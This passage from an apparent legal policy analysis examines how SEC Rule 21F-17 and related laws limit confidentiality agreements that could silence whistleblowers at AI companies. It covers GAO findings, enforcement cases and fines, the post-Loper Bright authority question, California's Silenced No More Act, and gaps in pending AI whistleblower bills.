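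GAO collected opinions about broad confidentiality agreements from people with direct experience, but it didn't measure how many workers had stayed silent or compare companies that use such agreements with companies that don't. Sayidali and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that GAO found these agreements discourage reporting.

The best evidence in GAO's report comes from officials at the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates scams and unfair competition. They told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate, or had limited what they told the agency, because of a confidentiality agreement. Others talked only after warning the company under investigation, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. These accounts come from real investigations, but GAO gives no numbers.

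The clauses do some harm, but nobody knows how much. The objection is a good argument for small fines in cases like Monolith's, where people could report freely and only 22 had signed, but a weak reason to leave the clauses in place, since a company can fix them by adding a few sentences. It also doesn't fit Brink's, whose lawyers had received the right wording and made the agreement harsher.

Bishop's question about the SEC's authority is more serious. Section 21F forbids retaliation and creates awards, but it doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, so the SEC relies on its general power to make rules that carry out the section. Companies have nearly always settled these cases, so judges have had few chances to consider whether that power is enough. In *SEC v. Collector's Coffee*, a private company had made investors promise not to contact the SEC as a condition of getting their money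 back, and in 2020 a federal court in New York let the SEC's claim under the rule go ahead. But that was before the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* to stop deferring to agencies, and an AI company with enough money to fight could ask another court to decide differently.

### What the rule leaves out

Only the SEC can bring a case under Rule 21F-17, so Ruth can't sue her company for making her sign an agreement that violates it. If the company sued her for reporting to the SEC, she could use the rule in her defense. She could also point to the Exchange Act, which voids contract terms that waive compliance with the SEC's rules. She would probably win, but she might have to hire a lawyer.

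Of the four federal agencies that GAO examined, only the SEC takes action against the agreements themselves. The Federal Trade Commission has declared that companies can't enforce agreements that obstruct its investigations, but it has no rule like the SEC's. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration mostly deals with the problem when reviewing settlements of retaliation complaints, and it won't close a case if the settlement limits someone's right to report to the government.

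The rule also doesn't protect someone who wants to warn the public. It covers conversations with the SEC about possible securities violations, but not conversations with journalists or academics. OpenAI could have complied by adding a sentence that let people talk to the SEC and keep any award, while keeping its lifelong ban on criticizing the company in public. Daniel Kokotajlo would have faced the same choice between his equity and his freedom to speak.

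California law gives more protection to people leaving a job there. According to GAO, the state's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, stops employers from using non-disparagement terms in exit agreements to prevent people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The agreement must state that they can still disclose such acts. The act also covers disclosures made outside the government, but not warnings about dangers that break no law.

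The fines are also small for a large AI developer. NeuStar paid about $730 for each agreement, and Brink's paid $50 or less for each person it hired on its harshest terms. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million, the largest penalty of its kind when GAO counted the cases. That equals the equity of about nine people with stakes like Kokotajlo's, and about 0.16% of the $11 billion that OpenAI had reportedly raised in its latest round by early November. A fine of that size wouldn't make a large AI developer change its agreements. Bad publicity might, as it did at OpenAI. So might an order like those given to KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's, which had to try to contact everyone who had signed and tell them that they were free to report.

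Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the rule for AI companies. The AI whistleblower bills now before Congress would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower, but wouldn't make it illegal to ask her to sign one. That helps someone who has already spoken up and is facing a lawsuit, but does little for a researcher who is still deciding whether to report and believes her contract forbids it.

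### Have the cases continued since 2025?

GAO counts 32 cases in which the SEC used the rule between 2011 and November 2024. Eleven came in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the most in any year. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in a case that was mainly about weaknesses in its investment models. Two Sigma had also made departing staff declare that they had filed no complaints with the government.

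The SEC's enforcement record since then is less clear. The rule was still in the eCFR in June 2026, but GAO's count stops in November 2024, and when Sayidali and colleagues described the SEC's enforcement of the rule in August 2026, their examples were from fiscal year 2024. This suggests that enforcement has slowed but doesn't prove it.

A slowdown would fit the SEC's shift toward fraud cases. In 2026, its chair, Paul Atkins, praised the departing enforcement director for that shift, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump*. An agency focused on fraud is likely to skip cases over a clause that nobody enforced. It would have more reason to act if a company used its agreements to hide a lie told to investors.

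An AI employee can still report the agreement itself. Breaking Rule 21F-17 violates the securities laws, so a worker who sends the SEC a contract she reasonably believes breaks the rule becomes a whistleblower, even if she knows nothing about what the company told investors. If her employer then fires her for sending it, she can sue under Section 21F. This is useful to a safety researcher whose other concerns have nothing to do with investors. But if the company fires her for warning that a model is dangerous, her report about the contract won't protect her, because it was about a different subject. She is also unlikely to receive an award for the report, since most fines under the rule are well below $1 million.
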